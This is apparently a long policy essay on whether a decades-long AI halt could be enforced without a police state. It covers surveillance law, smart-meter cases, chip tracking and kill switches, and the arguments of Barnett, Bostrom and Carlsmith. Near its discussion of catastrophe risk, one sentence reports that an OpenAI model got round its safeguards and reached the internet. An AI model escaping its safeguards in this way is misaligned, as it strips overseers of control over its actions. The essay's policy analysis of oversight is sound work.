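Continuous inspection of data centres would be strict but ordinary regulation. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that slaughterhouses cannot operate unless government inspectors are present. The Fourth Amendment gives businesses some protection against unreasonable searches. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court counted only four industries so closely regulated that owners can expect little privacy: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms,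 mining and running a junkyard. Congress might persuade courts to add large AI clusters to this list, or make inspections a condition of a licence. The few hundred companies affected would have lawyers to challenge abuses.

Homes have much stronger protection. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that a San Francisco tenant could refuse entry to a housing inspector who had no warrant. The Court also allowed judges to approve inspections of a whole area for reasons such as the age of its buildings, without evidence against any one household. A government might try to use these area warrants to look for hidden chips. But housing inspectors mainly want owners to fix problems such as bad wiring, whereas chip inspectors would be looking for evidence of a serious crime. Police normally need evidence about a particular home to search it for that purpose.

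Courts allow some searches without individual suspicion, such as airport screening, when the main purpose is not ordinary law enforcement. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks meant to catch drug offenders but said that a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. A government that feared superintelligence would surely compare a hidden training run to such an attack. That comparison would weaken as a halt went on, because a roadblock lasts hours and inspections to enforce a halt could continue for decades.

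The draft treaty would affect private individuals even before it covered ordinary PCs. Governments would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within 10 days and those above 100 within 100 days. Finding clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years. For these, Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners to hand over chips, watching repair shops and black markets, and running sting operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers. Police already use similar methods against drug and gun dealers. If a single PC became dangerous, these methods would help much less because a violator might already own one, and investigators would need evidence from inside homes.

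### Power records, heat and location

Heat is an obvious sign of a home cluster, but the Supreme Court has restricted how the government can look for it. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the court ruled that federal agents had conducted a search, and needed a warrant, when they pointed a thermal camera at a house. The camera could not see people or activity inside, but it showed that the garage roof was unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The ruling covers only devices "not in general public use", and thermal cameras are now sold as phone accessories, so that protection may weaken.

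The leading ruling on electricity data is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. The city had installed meters that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. It kept the data for up to three years, and residents could not opt out. The court held that collecting such data is a search because the data can reveal when people sleep, eat and go out. It also rejected the argument that people give up their privacy by choosing to buy electricity.

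Even so, the judges held that the search was reasonable. The city's utility collected the data to run the grid and would not give it to the police without a warrant or court order. They warned that they might decide differently if a city read the meters more often or gave police easier access.

Power monitoring for a halt would probably take readings more often than the city of Naperville's smart meters did and give law enforcement easier access to them, and its purpose would be to find violators. In the data-centre simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, meters needed at least two readings a second to detect training reliably, 1,800 times as many as Naperville collected.

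Sacramento's public utility searched customers' records for the police. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, represented the people who sued over it. It says the utility repeatedly searched the data of all 650,000 customers for signs of illegal cannabis growing over more than a decade and gave police more than 33,000 tips. EFF says the threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, and that one of the utility's analysts admitted to using 3,500 in a month. Analysts also noted that customers were Asian when explaining why a home looked suspicious. Deputies threatened to arrest a Vietnamese immigrant who refused to let them search his home. He had never grown cannabis and used more electricity because of a spinal injury.

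The police often found fish tanks, medical devices and cryptocurrency miners, according to Reason. The utility argued that the law required it to hand over the data. A state court disagreed and ended the programme for violating a California privacy statute, but dismissed the claim that the searches also violated the state constitution.

Sixteen H100s at about 1 kW each would use about 11,700 kWh in a month, which would have exceeded even Sacramento's original threshold. Four would use about 2,900 kWh, less than that analyst's home. One RTX 5090 running constantly would use about 420 kWh, roughly half as much as an average American household, and nobody could pick it out from a monthly total.

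More frequent readings would help, but false alarms would still overwhelm investigators. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100 million homes hid a training run, and that home meters matched the simulations' 96% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate. Investigators would flag 960 violators and about a million innocent households. A judge would be unlikely to approve a search based on a flag that is wrong about 999 times in 1,000.

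Location checks on chips raise a similar problem. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a suspect's phone location records from a phone company. The Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), police had made Google identify phones within 150 metres of a robbed credit union, then obtained about two hours of one man's location data. The majority held that this was a search even though the period was short and he had agreed to share his location with Google.

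A signal that only places a gaming card within 1,000 km reveals much less than a phone does, and a court might not call collecting it a search. A system that recorded each card's exact address would be harder to defend. The Supreme Court also left open whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. In that case, the police began with a place and worked towards a suspect. This matters for a halt because an order for an electricity company to list every home whose power use resembled AI training would work in much the same way.

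### Proportionality in Europe

European courts mostly ask whether an intrusion is proportionate to its purpose. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere with these only under a clear law, for a legitimate aim such as national security, and as far as is necessary in a democratic society.

This test can permit monitoring of people whom nobody suspects. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats, but it ruled against Britain, partly because a government minister approved the warrants instead of an independent body. Warrant applications also did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts needed no prior approval for terms linked to a particular person. A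 search for hidden AI training might pass this test if an independent body approved it, limited its scope and reviewed it afterwards.

EU law is stricter about how long such measures last. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's highest court ruled that governments may order phone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic data to protect national security, but only when facing a serious threat. The orders must be for a limited period, which governments may renew if the threat persists. Governments could argue that the danger from AI persists throughout a halt, but renewing the orders for decades would make an exceptional measure routine. Political opposition could also stop monitoring before a court did. In 2009 the Dutch Senate blocked a plan for compulsory smart meters, partly over privacy.

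### Work and association

A halt would affect AI researchers first. Under Article IX of the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or who now worked in neighbouring fields, and keep track of where they worked. The officials could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with such researchers, punish violations and collect reports from people who made a restricted discovery by accident.

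Scher and colleagues cite as precedents nuclear inspectors' interviews with plant operators and the centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Both comparisons are loose, because nuclear inspectors interview people about the sites where they work, and scientists could turn down the centre's jobs. The draft treaty does not specify whether a researcher could refuse an interview. It does let the researcher's home government supervise the interview, but that would protect an American from Chinese officials better than it would protect a Chinese researcher from the Chinese government.

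The Fifth Amendment lets people in the United States refuse to give answers that could help convict them. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that this right does not cover a fear of prosecution abroad. The court left room for an exception where countries cooperate closely to prosecute a shared offence, as members of this treaty might. A researcher who had to answer could face heavy punishment. Scher and colleagues think penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

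Monitoring could also discourage lawful contact between researchers. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court barred Alabama from demanding a civil-rights group's membership list because exposure would deter people from joining. A register of researchers' employers is less intrusive, but scientists might still avoid conferences or collaborators that could get them questioned. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated American researchers' links to China. The department ended it after critics argued that it treated researchers of Chinese descent unfairly.

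Article X, by contrast, would give some workers more protection. It would void any clause in an employment contract that stopped someone from reporting a violation, forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues note that paying for reports might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a separate Senate bill would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the fines collected. Rewards are familiar when employees report a company, but if enforcement reached single computers, most of the people with anything to report would be the owners' relatives, flatmates and friends.

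### The right to control one's own computer

A training limiter would conflict with the view, common among digital-rights groups, that owners should decide what their machines run. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has campaigned for years against manufacturers' locks on devices and built-in access for governments. Its lawyers represented Bernstein in the encryption case, and in 2016 it challenged a 1998 copyright law that makes it illegal to break certain digital locks, arguing that the law suppresses research and speech. A federal appeals court rejected its broad challenge in 2024. So Congress could probably make it a crime to disable a limiter, although a researcher who published a flaw in one might still have a free-speech defence.

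EFF's position on tracking follows from its view of location data. It filed a brief in *Chatrie* with the American Civil Liberties Union and others, and welcomed the ruling that even short-term tracking of people's movements is a search. The same reasoning would apply to a laptop that reported its location, since laptops travel with their owners.

Critics of mandatory chip security also point to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which encrypted phone calls but let the American government decode them. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses the same example and rejects comparisons between mandatory chip security and "find my phone" features, because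 those features are optional and user-controlled.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, the pending American bill on locating exported chips, reply that it does not require this. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill does not require a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that excludes consumer hardware, but Tom's Hardware's *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech* reported that the bill would cover high-end gaming cards.

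A prolonged halt could not offer the same reassurances. The draft treaty would let its Executive Council remotely switch off chips in monitored facilities if inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, and any control on home training would have to cover consumer hardware. Switching off someone's computer would raise a due-process question, because the Constitution requires fair procedures before the government takes property. Owners would normally expect notice and a chance to object, and even a low error rate would produce many objections.

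Location data would give investigators little in return. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, since a server in Singapore might be used by an American company or by a front with links to China. Location means even less for a home computer, because it is the same whether the owner is playing a game or taking part in a banned training run.

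### Proposed safeguards

Scher and colleagues suggest limiting misuse of the new powers through a narrow scope, control by several countries and transparency. The research ban would cover only work that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. But the treaty's technical body could widen the definition of restricted research and lower the thresholds, so the powers could apply to many more people without a vote in any legislature. Sacramento's falling threshold shows how much a test for suspicion can loosen. National laws could guard against this by requiring new legislation before any measure applied to private homes.

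Shared control would mostly protect governments from each other. Under the draft treaty, both the United States and China would have to approve a challenge inspection, no country would face more than 20 a year, and the inspected country would have a say in choosing the inspectors. These rules would not protect citizens from their own governments. Only governments can raise a dispute under the treaty, so a researcher who lost a job or an owner who lost a computer would depend on national courts. The kind of independent approval that *Big Brother Watch* requires would also have to come from national law.

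Transparency would conflict with secrecy. Inspectors would see trade secrets and military sites, so the draft keeps most findings confidential. Governments could still publish the number of inspections, interviews and false alarms without naming anyone. Whistleblowers would face a more serious conflict. The technical body would have to hide their identities unless disclosure was strictly necessary, but it would also have to pass all information relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Chinese engineer would need to know which rule takes priority before reporting a Chinese violation.

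Privacy-preserving checks look most promising in data centres. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job on a sealed machine and report only whether the results matched. Scher and colleagues want to design such checks so that inspectors never see users' data or military secrets, and they expect that secure chips will eventually reduce the need for visits. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to stay on site.

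In a home, a meter could analyse power use locally and send a signal only when it detected training, without revealing when the family slept. American law offers some support for this idea. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a police dog's sniff of a car during a traffic stop was not a search, because it could reveal only illegal drugs. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), however, the Court ruled that bringing a drug dog to a front door was a search. A training detector would also reveal legal activity, because students and hobbyists would still be training small models at home, and a power meter could not distinguish their projects from one household's share of a banned run.

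## Would a decades-long halt require a police state?

If algorithms improved until ordinary PCs could train dangerous AI, governments would have to either override many protections for speech, homes and property or let the halt fail. Matthew Barnett argued in his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that probably only a global police state could sustain a halt for more than a few decades.

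### Barnett's argument

Barnett is writing about legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. By advanced AI he means systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He reasons as follows:

1. Training gets cheap. As chips and algorithms improve, people all over the world will eventually be able to afford to train human-level AI, even if a ban makes chips much more expensive for a time.
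2. Breaking the ban pays. AI could replace human labour, so a country that developed it alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, where the gain from defecting is much smaller.
3. Countries would therefore need very strong global coordination, probably a world government, to hold each other to the ban. If some refused to join, this might mean war.
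4. Controlling chips would not be enough, because much algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and papers that anyone can read online. Stopping it would take worldwide monitoring and a police force that suppresses what most people consider free speech.
5. Enforcement has to be stronger than the temptation to cheat, and the temptation is enormous. Over more than a few decades, only a global police state is likely to be strong enough.

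Barnett admits that the conclusion is uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate.

Barnett also expects a temporary halt to drag on. Germany suspended nuclear power for three months in 2011, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. AI developers might be unable for decades to prove that their systems are safe, and lifting the halt would become riskier every year as unused chips and algorithms accumulated. Barnett thinks a police state would do damage that outlasted the halt, and points out that East Germans vote differently from West Germans long after reunification.

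Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same 2023 debate, opposes a halt for two independent reasons. Belrose thinks that governments are unlikely ever to agree on a global halt that works, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny to an unacceptable level. Belrose counts such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and so as comparable to the disaster a halt is meant to prevent.

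### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Barnett's picture of the police state comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than caution.

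Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The government bans nuclear physics, but dismissed physicists guess the reason, some of them tell their colleagues, and scientists abroad make the same discovery. Governments then have to confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants and raid homes. He calls this the optimistic scenario, since law and order collapse in the pessimistic one.

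Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems that involve vital security interests. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

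In the passage Barnett quotes, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs round the neck. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to "freedom officers", who can call the police.

Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. An online post, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, quotes his conclusion that general protection would require both much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. He says this gives a "pro tanto reason" for more surveillance, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, who complains that critics often misread Bostrom, quotes his statement that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to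 the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom also describes narrower measures that would give partial protection, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

Cheap AI training could make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. He notes that the more destructive a single incident is, the harder it can be to cause and still leave the world vulnerable. If one superintelligence could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, the world would be vulnerable long before every PC could train one. Someone careless or greedy could cause the catastrophe without wanting it. But unlike Bostrom's imaginary bomb, a dangerous AI model takes a lot of computing as well as a secret, so governments would have more time to act after a leak than they do in his story.

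### Would governments give up first?

A reader of Barnett's essay replied that people and governments would almost certainly rather end a halt than live under totalitarianism. If so, pushing for a halt hardly increases the risk of tyranny. Barnett answered that totalitarianism is not far-fetched. About 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and totalitarian governments ruled Germany, the Soviet Union and China in the last century.

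The reader is probably right about a sudden choice between freedom tags and AI development. But governments would more likely tighten controls gradually, as Sacramento's utility did when it lowered its threshold for reporting customers to the police. An authoritarian government could order home inspections that American courts would block, so the halt might fail first in democracies.

If governments gave up enforcing the halt, there would be no global police state, but Barnett would still be right that a very long halt is unworkable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes a pause that holds until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, when nobody can govern it. If the halt collapsed then, the danger would be in millions of homes instead of a few companies. Supporters of a halt who answer Barnett by saying that governments would give up therefore need a plan for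 ending it earlier.

### Can governments stop the trends at source?

Barnett's argument assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving. Defenders of a halt reply that governments could stop this improvement by banning large-scale investment in better methods. Home computers would then never become dangerous, and governments would not need to watch everyone. Another reader of Barnett's essay doubted that hardware would keep improving under a ban that made it ten times more expensive, since high profits pay for much of the progress.

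The reply is strong for chips, which only a few companies can make, but weaker for algorithms. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, has written an essay in a personal capacity on restraining AI development. He thinks a government that made a serious effort could deter most illegal AI research within its own borders, much as governments already ban work on biological weapons. Checking other countries would be far harder. The United States might be able to confirm that China was not building new data centres, but could hardly confirm that it had no secret research team. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite the international ban. Carlsmith writes that surveillance thorough enough to rule out such projects everywhere would be "extremely scary", much more so than monitoring chips.

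He also calculates how much time a halt would gain if secret research continued at the old pace. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a violator with a tenth of a halted leader's computing power catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If algorithms improve only 1.2-fold a year, the most likely rate under a well-enforced research ban, the same violators would need about 13 and 25 years. So a research ban can help a lot without catching every researcher, as long as it keeps the field small.

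The same rates determine when Barnett's problem would arise. If a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP to train at first and home computers got no faster, they could train one after about 20 years with research still legal, and after more than half a century under an effective research ban. Barnett's "few decades" is therefore about right in the first case but probably too short in the second. The problem could arise much sooner if there were a breakthrough or if one large country refused to take part.

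Defenders of an AI research ban often compare it to controls on nuclear weapons, but the comparison is only partly helpful. Scientists can apparently publish basic research on enriching uranium with lasers, and the authorities take an interest when somebody tries to build a working system. A better AI training method could be useful as soon as someone published it, so officials would have to intervene much earlier. More people would also want to work on AI independently than on bombs.

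### Would every country want to cheat?

In Barnett's comparison with tax havens, a country gains by cheating whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith thinks AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If both hold back, the risk falls to 10%, and the resulting world order falls between one led by your country and one led by the rival. Suppose your government values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared order at 70 and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, racing ahead is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and holding back is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63. If the rival races, building superintelligence first is still worth 50, but letting the rival build it first is worth only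 0.4 × 40 = 16. So your government should hold back as long as its rival does, and race if its rival races.

The answer changes if the government fears its rival's victory as much as extinction. If both are worth 0 and a shared order is worth 50, holding back is worth only 45, and the government should race. The answer also changes if officials doubt that AI is dangerous, and Carlsmith accepts that such a government might race regardless. Barnett's claim that cheating benefits governments therefore depends partly on what they believe. A halt lasting decades would have to survive many changes of leadership, and any new leader might think the danger exaggerated.

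### Safer computers, norms and supply chains

Two decades would also give engineers time to make home computers safer. Some defenders of a halt suggest that powerful AI chips should run only code that an authority has approved, while ordinary processors stay unrestricted. iPhones and games consoles already work similarly. Critics point out that people who dislike those restrictions can buy a device without them, and that a legal requirement would take that choice away.

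There would probably be enough time to develop tamper-resistant chips and replace most old machines if governments started while home computers still looked harmless. Bostrom similarly argues that protection against some black balls has to exist before the invention does. Chips that run only approved code would let officials control training without recording what people do at home, but a repressive government could also use them to block programs it disliked. Alternatively, people could rent powerful chips in monitored data centres instead of owning them, similar to Bostrom's proposal for DNA synthesis.

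Norms could reduce the need for enforcement. One reader of Barnett's essay wrote that if AI barely changed between 2030 and 2230, the most likely explanation would be strong norms against building it, together with controls on hardware and its supply chain. But the reader would be very surprised if governments could separate dangerous computing from harmless computing without monitoring everyone.

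Barnett's examples partly support this reply. Many countries ban human cloning and the editing of genes that children inherit, and have not needed police states to do it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom writes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had any. But a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and cloning people offers little money or power. AI offers a great deal of both, and it would need less and less hardware unless the research ban worked. Supply-chain controls therefore work best while dangerous training still takes scarce chips. Norms can make researchers reluctant to join a secret project, but they are less likely to restrain a government that thinks AI could win it a war.

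### Which path concentrates more power?

Carlsmith worries mainly that a halt could concentrate power, even without any surveillance of homes. He worries less about domestic regulators, because they could approve AI systems without building any, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Rival countries have no neutral agency to do this. Inspectors would need to know a new system's secrets to judge whether it was safe, and the United States would expect Chinese members of an international inspectorate to pass those secrets on. Governments might therefore merge AI development into a single project, or let one country enforce the rules through military dominance.

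A halt that allowed no new systems would avoid this problem at first, because nobody would be building more powerful AI. The problem would return when governments wanted to lift the halt. Scher and colleagues make a cautious, globally monitored development project one of their conditions for lifting the restrictions, and whoever ran that project would have extraordinary power.

Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled AI development could concentrate power even more. Carlsmith agrees that companies and governments could both gain dangerous amounts of power without a halt, and adds that a halt could give countries time to adapt their checks and balances. Even a government that did not fear losing control of AI might join to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. But he also warns that democracies could restrain themselves while authoritarian countries catch up.

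Barnett concedes that there is a decent argument for preventing AI because it makes totalitarianism easier. But he thinks building a totalitarian state to prevent it would be self-defeating. This objection is much stronger against a halt that has come to depend on policing homes than against one that only monitors data centres. Inspecting data centres gives a government far less power than sole control of superintelligence would. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses, which end a power unless lawmakers renew it. The MIRI draft has no automatic end date.

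### How likely is a catastrophe?

The table separates the claims that evidence could settle from those that depend on the length of a halt or the probability of disaster.

| Claim | What it depends on | How strong it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups will be able to train dangerous AI | Empirical: the rate of progress under a halt | Strong if research stays legal, weaker under a research ban |
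| Stopping algorithmic research means policing speech worldwide | Empirical: how much small groups contribute, and how many countries cooperate | Strong for stopping all research, weaker for slowing it |
| Countries gain by breaking the ban | How dangerous their leaders think AI is | Strong only if they think the risk is low |
| Only a police state could hold the halt | The length of the halt | Weak for a few years, plausible after several decades |
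| A police state would be worse than the risk it prevents | The probability of an AI catastrophe | Disputed |

Barnett accepts that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. In 2023 he saw no strong evidence of such a catastrophe. GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and he expected companies to train AI systems to be kind. In the discussion below his essay, he put the probability of human extinction within a century at about 65% if no AI cared about people at all, and about 25% if a few did or if they cared slightly. His optimism therefore depends on training working well. One of OpenAI's models has since got round its safeguards and reached the internet, which weakens the argument from GPT-4's good behaviour but does not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

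Bostrom's 2026 paper goes further, though it considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by preventing ageing. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. When he allows for safety research, most of his models recommend a delay of a few years at most. He would move quickly until AI systems are nearly ready for full deployment, then be prepared to pause briefly.

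The paper also lists ways a pause could backfire. Enforcing one might require "a strong control apparatus" that pushes the future in a more totalitarian direction, and a tightly enforced global ban might become permanent. Looser enforcement would leave AI development to secret projects and the least cooperative states. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Critics reply that the world already controls nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without global totalitarianism, and that controlling large data centres is no harder at present. This is a good answer for the early years of a halt, but Bostrom also worries about a global regime that never ends. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom calculates that older people should generally want superintelligence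 sooner, but Haggstrom, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Carlsmith responds to Bostrom with his own calculation. He considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations when humanity's whole future is at risk. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

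On these assumptions, the case for waiting weakens over time because the easiest safety research comes first and enforcement becomes more intrusive as training gets cheaper. Carlsmith therefore supports preparing for a halt but doubts that governments could, or should, sustain one for decades. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic about how long safety research will take, so they want governments to be able to sustain a halt for that long.

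## What are the alternatives to ever tighter enforcement?

Enforcing a halt becomes more intrusive the longer it lasts, so the simplest way to reduce the burden is to keep the halt short. Governments could also set the limit on AI capabilities well below the dangerous level, prepare society for the AI abilities that will spread despite the halt, or deliberately end the halt before enforcement fails.

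### A short halt

A limit that has to last only a year or two hardly needs tightening. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a dangerous model would need a ninth of the original compute after two years. At 1.7-fold a year, the most likely rate if research stays legal, it would need about a third. Governments could set the limit at a ninth of the level they thought necessary on the first day and then leave it alone. To also allow for a discovery as large as the transformer, they would need to start at about a 65th of that level. They could ignore home computers, which would take at least three years to match 16 H100s even at the threefold rate.

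Anthropic's chief executive wants about this much time, but he would get it through a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he would use the time to improve day-to-day security, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insists China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime.

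*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a waiting period instead. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models, and a regulator could extend the wait.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Its six-week postponement of pre-training would gain only two or three days, because other research continued. These are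 medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that Amodei's measures would gain much less than the year or two he wants.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a stronger measure in *d/acc* (2025), for use if legal liability is not enough. Governments would be able to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a security chip that kept it running only if it received three signatures every week, each from a different international body. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work on every machine, so the bodies could not exempt an army from a shutdown. Buterin would leave out consumer hardware, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from adding it later.

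If the largest possible training run shrank in proportion to computing, a 90% cut would offset just over two years of threefold annual progress, and a 99% cut just over four, without anyone tightening the limit during the pause. Buterin still calls his scheme a stopgap, because he expects laptops to match a supercomputer's abilities about five years later. Matching it in training would probably take longer. If algorithms improved threefold a year and PCs by 20%, a PC with a third of an H100's speed would take about ten years to catch up with a data centre of 100,000 H100s. Algorithms would have to improve tenfold a year for it to catch up in five.

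The main objection is that a year or two is not enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an international deal because the American lead over China is far shorter. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They also doubt that AI systems could do the missing safety research quickly. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, stronger ones would be more dangerous to build, and researchers might be unable to trust either.

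Buterin replies that a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. Nobody has tested this for alignment research, and an emergency could just as easily produce hurried work. But a short halt can be worthwhile without solving the problem completely, and even Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially.

A short halt also needs preparation. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors could take two years to find all the clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, so a two-year halt might end before they finished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, recommends first building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development on demand. Governments that disagree about the danger could still build it together. But AI progress would continue until someone used it, and with each year of waiting, inspectors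 would have to look for smaller amounts of compute.

### A limit set by breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let the country keep enriching uranium but limited its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. These limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. The breakout time has to be long enough for inspectors to notice a violation and for other governments to respond.

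An essay published online in September 2026 applies the idea to AI. Regulators would set the limit low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would need two or three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The essay proposes this margin because estimates of AI progress are poor. If regulators aim for three years and are badly wrong, they may still have one year, but if they aim for one year, they could have only four months.

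For a single training run, the calculation is

breakout time = compute needed / speed of the chips a violator could use

The table shows how many H100s, running at half capacity, one owner could hold under this rule.

| Compute a dangerous model needs | Limit for a three-year breakout time | Limit for a one-year breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 21 H100s | 64 H100s |
| 10^25 FLOP | 210 | 640 |
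| 10^26 FLOP | 2,100 | 6,400 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 21,000 | 64,000 |

MIRI's limit of 16 H100s gives about four years if a dangerous model needs 10^24 FLOP. Satellites can't track sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, so for most rows of the table inspectors would have to rely on chip ownership records.

Governments still have to tighten the limit as algorithms improve, but the margin gives them time to do it. If they started with a three-year margin and tightened the limit when one year was left, they could wait one year if algorithms improved threefold a year, two years at 1.7-fold and six years at 1.2-fold. A discovery like the transformer would immediately cut a three-year margin to five months, and they would have to tighten the limit right away.

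Regulators could restore the margin in two ways. If a better training method leaked, they could lower the permitted level of capability and order companies to delete the weights of their strongest models. If somebody published a powerful model that nobody could recall, they could reduce the number of chips each owner may hold. The two measures are partly interchangeable, since regulators could allow more chips if the permitted models were weaker. The essay's author thinks full self-improvement may be only a year or two away at the current pace, which is less than the margin the rule requires. The author would therefore start by deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models.

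However, AI is harder to measure than uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and calculate how much more enrichment it needs, but nobody has a unit for how far a permitted model is from a dangerous one. A better AI model also helps its owner build the next one, while enriched uranium doesn't speed up centrifuges, so the last stage before a dangerous model could be the quickest. The table leaves this out.

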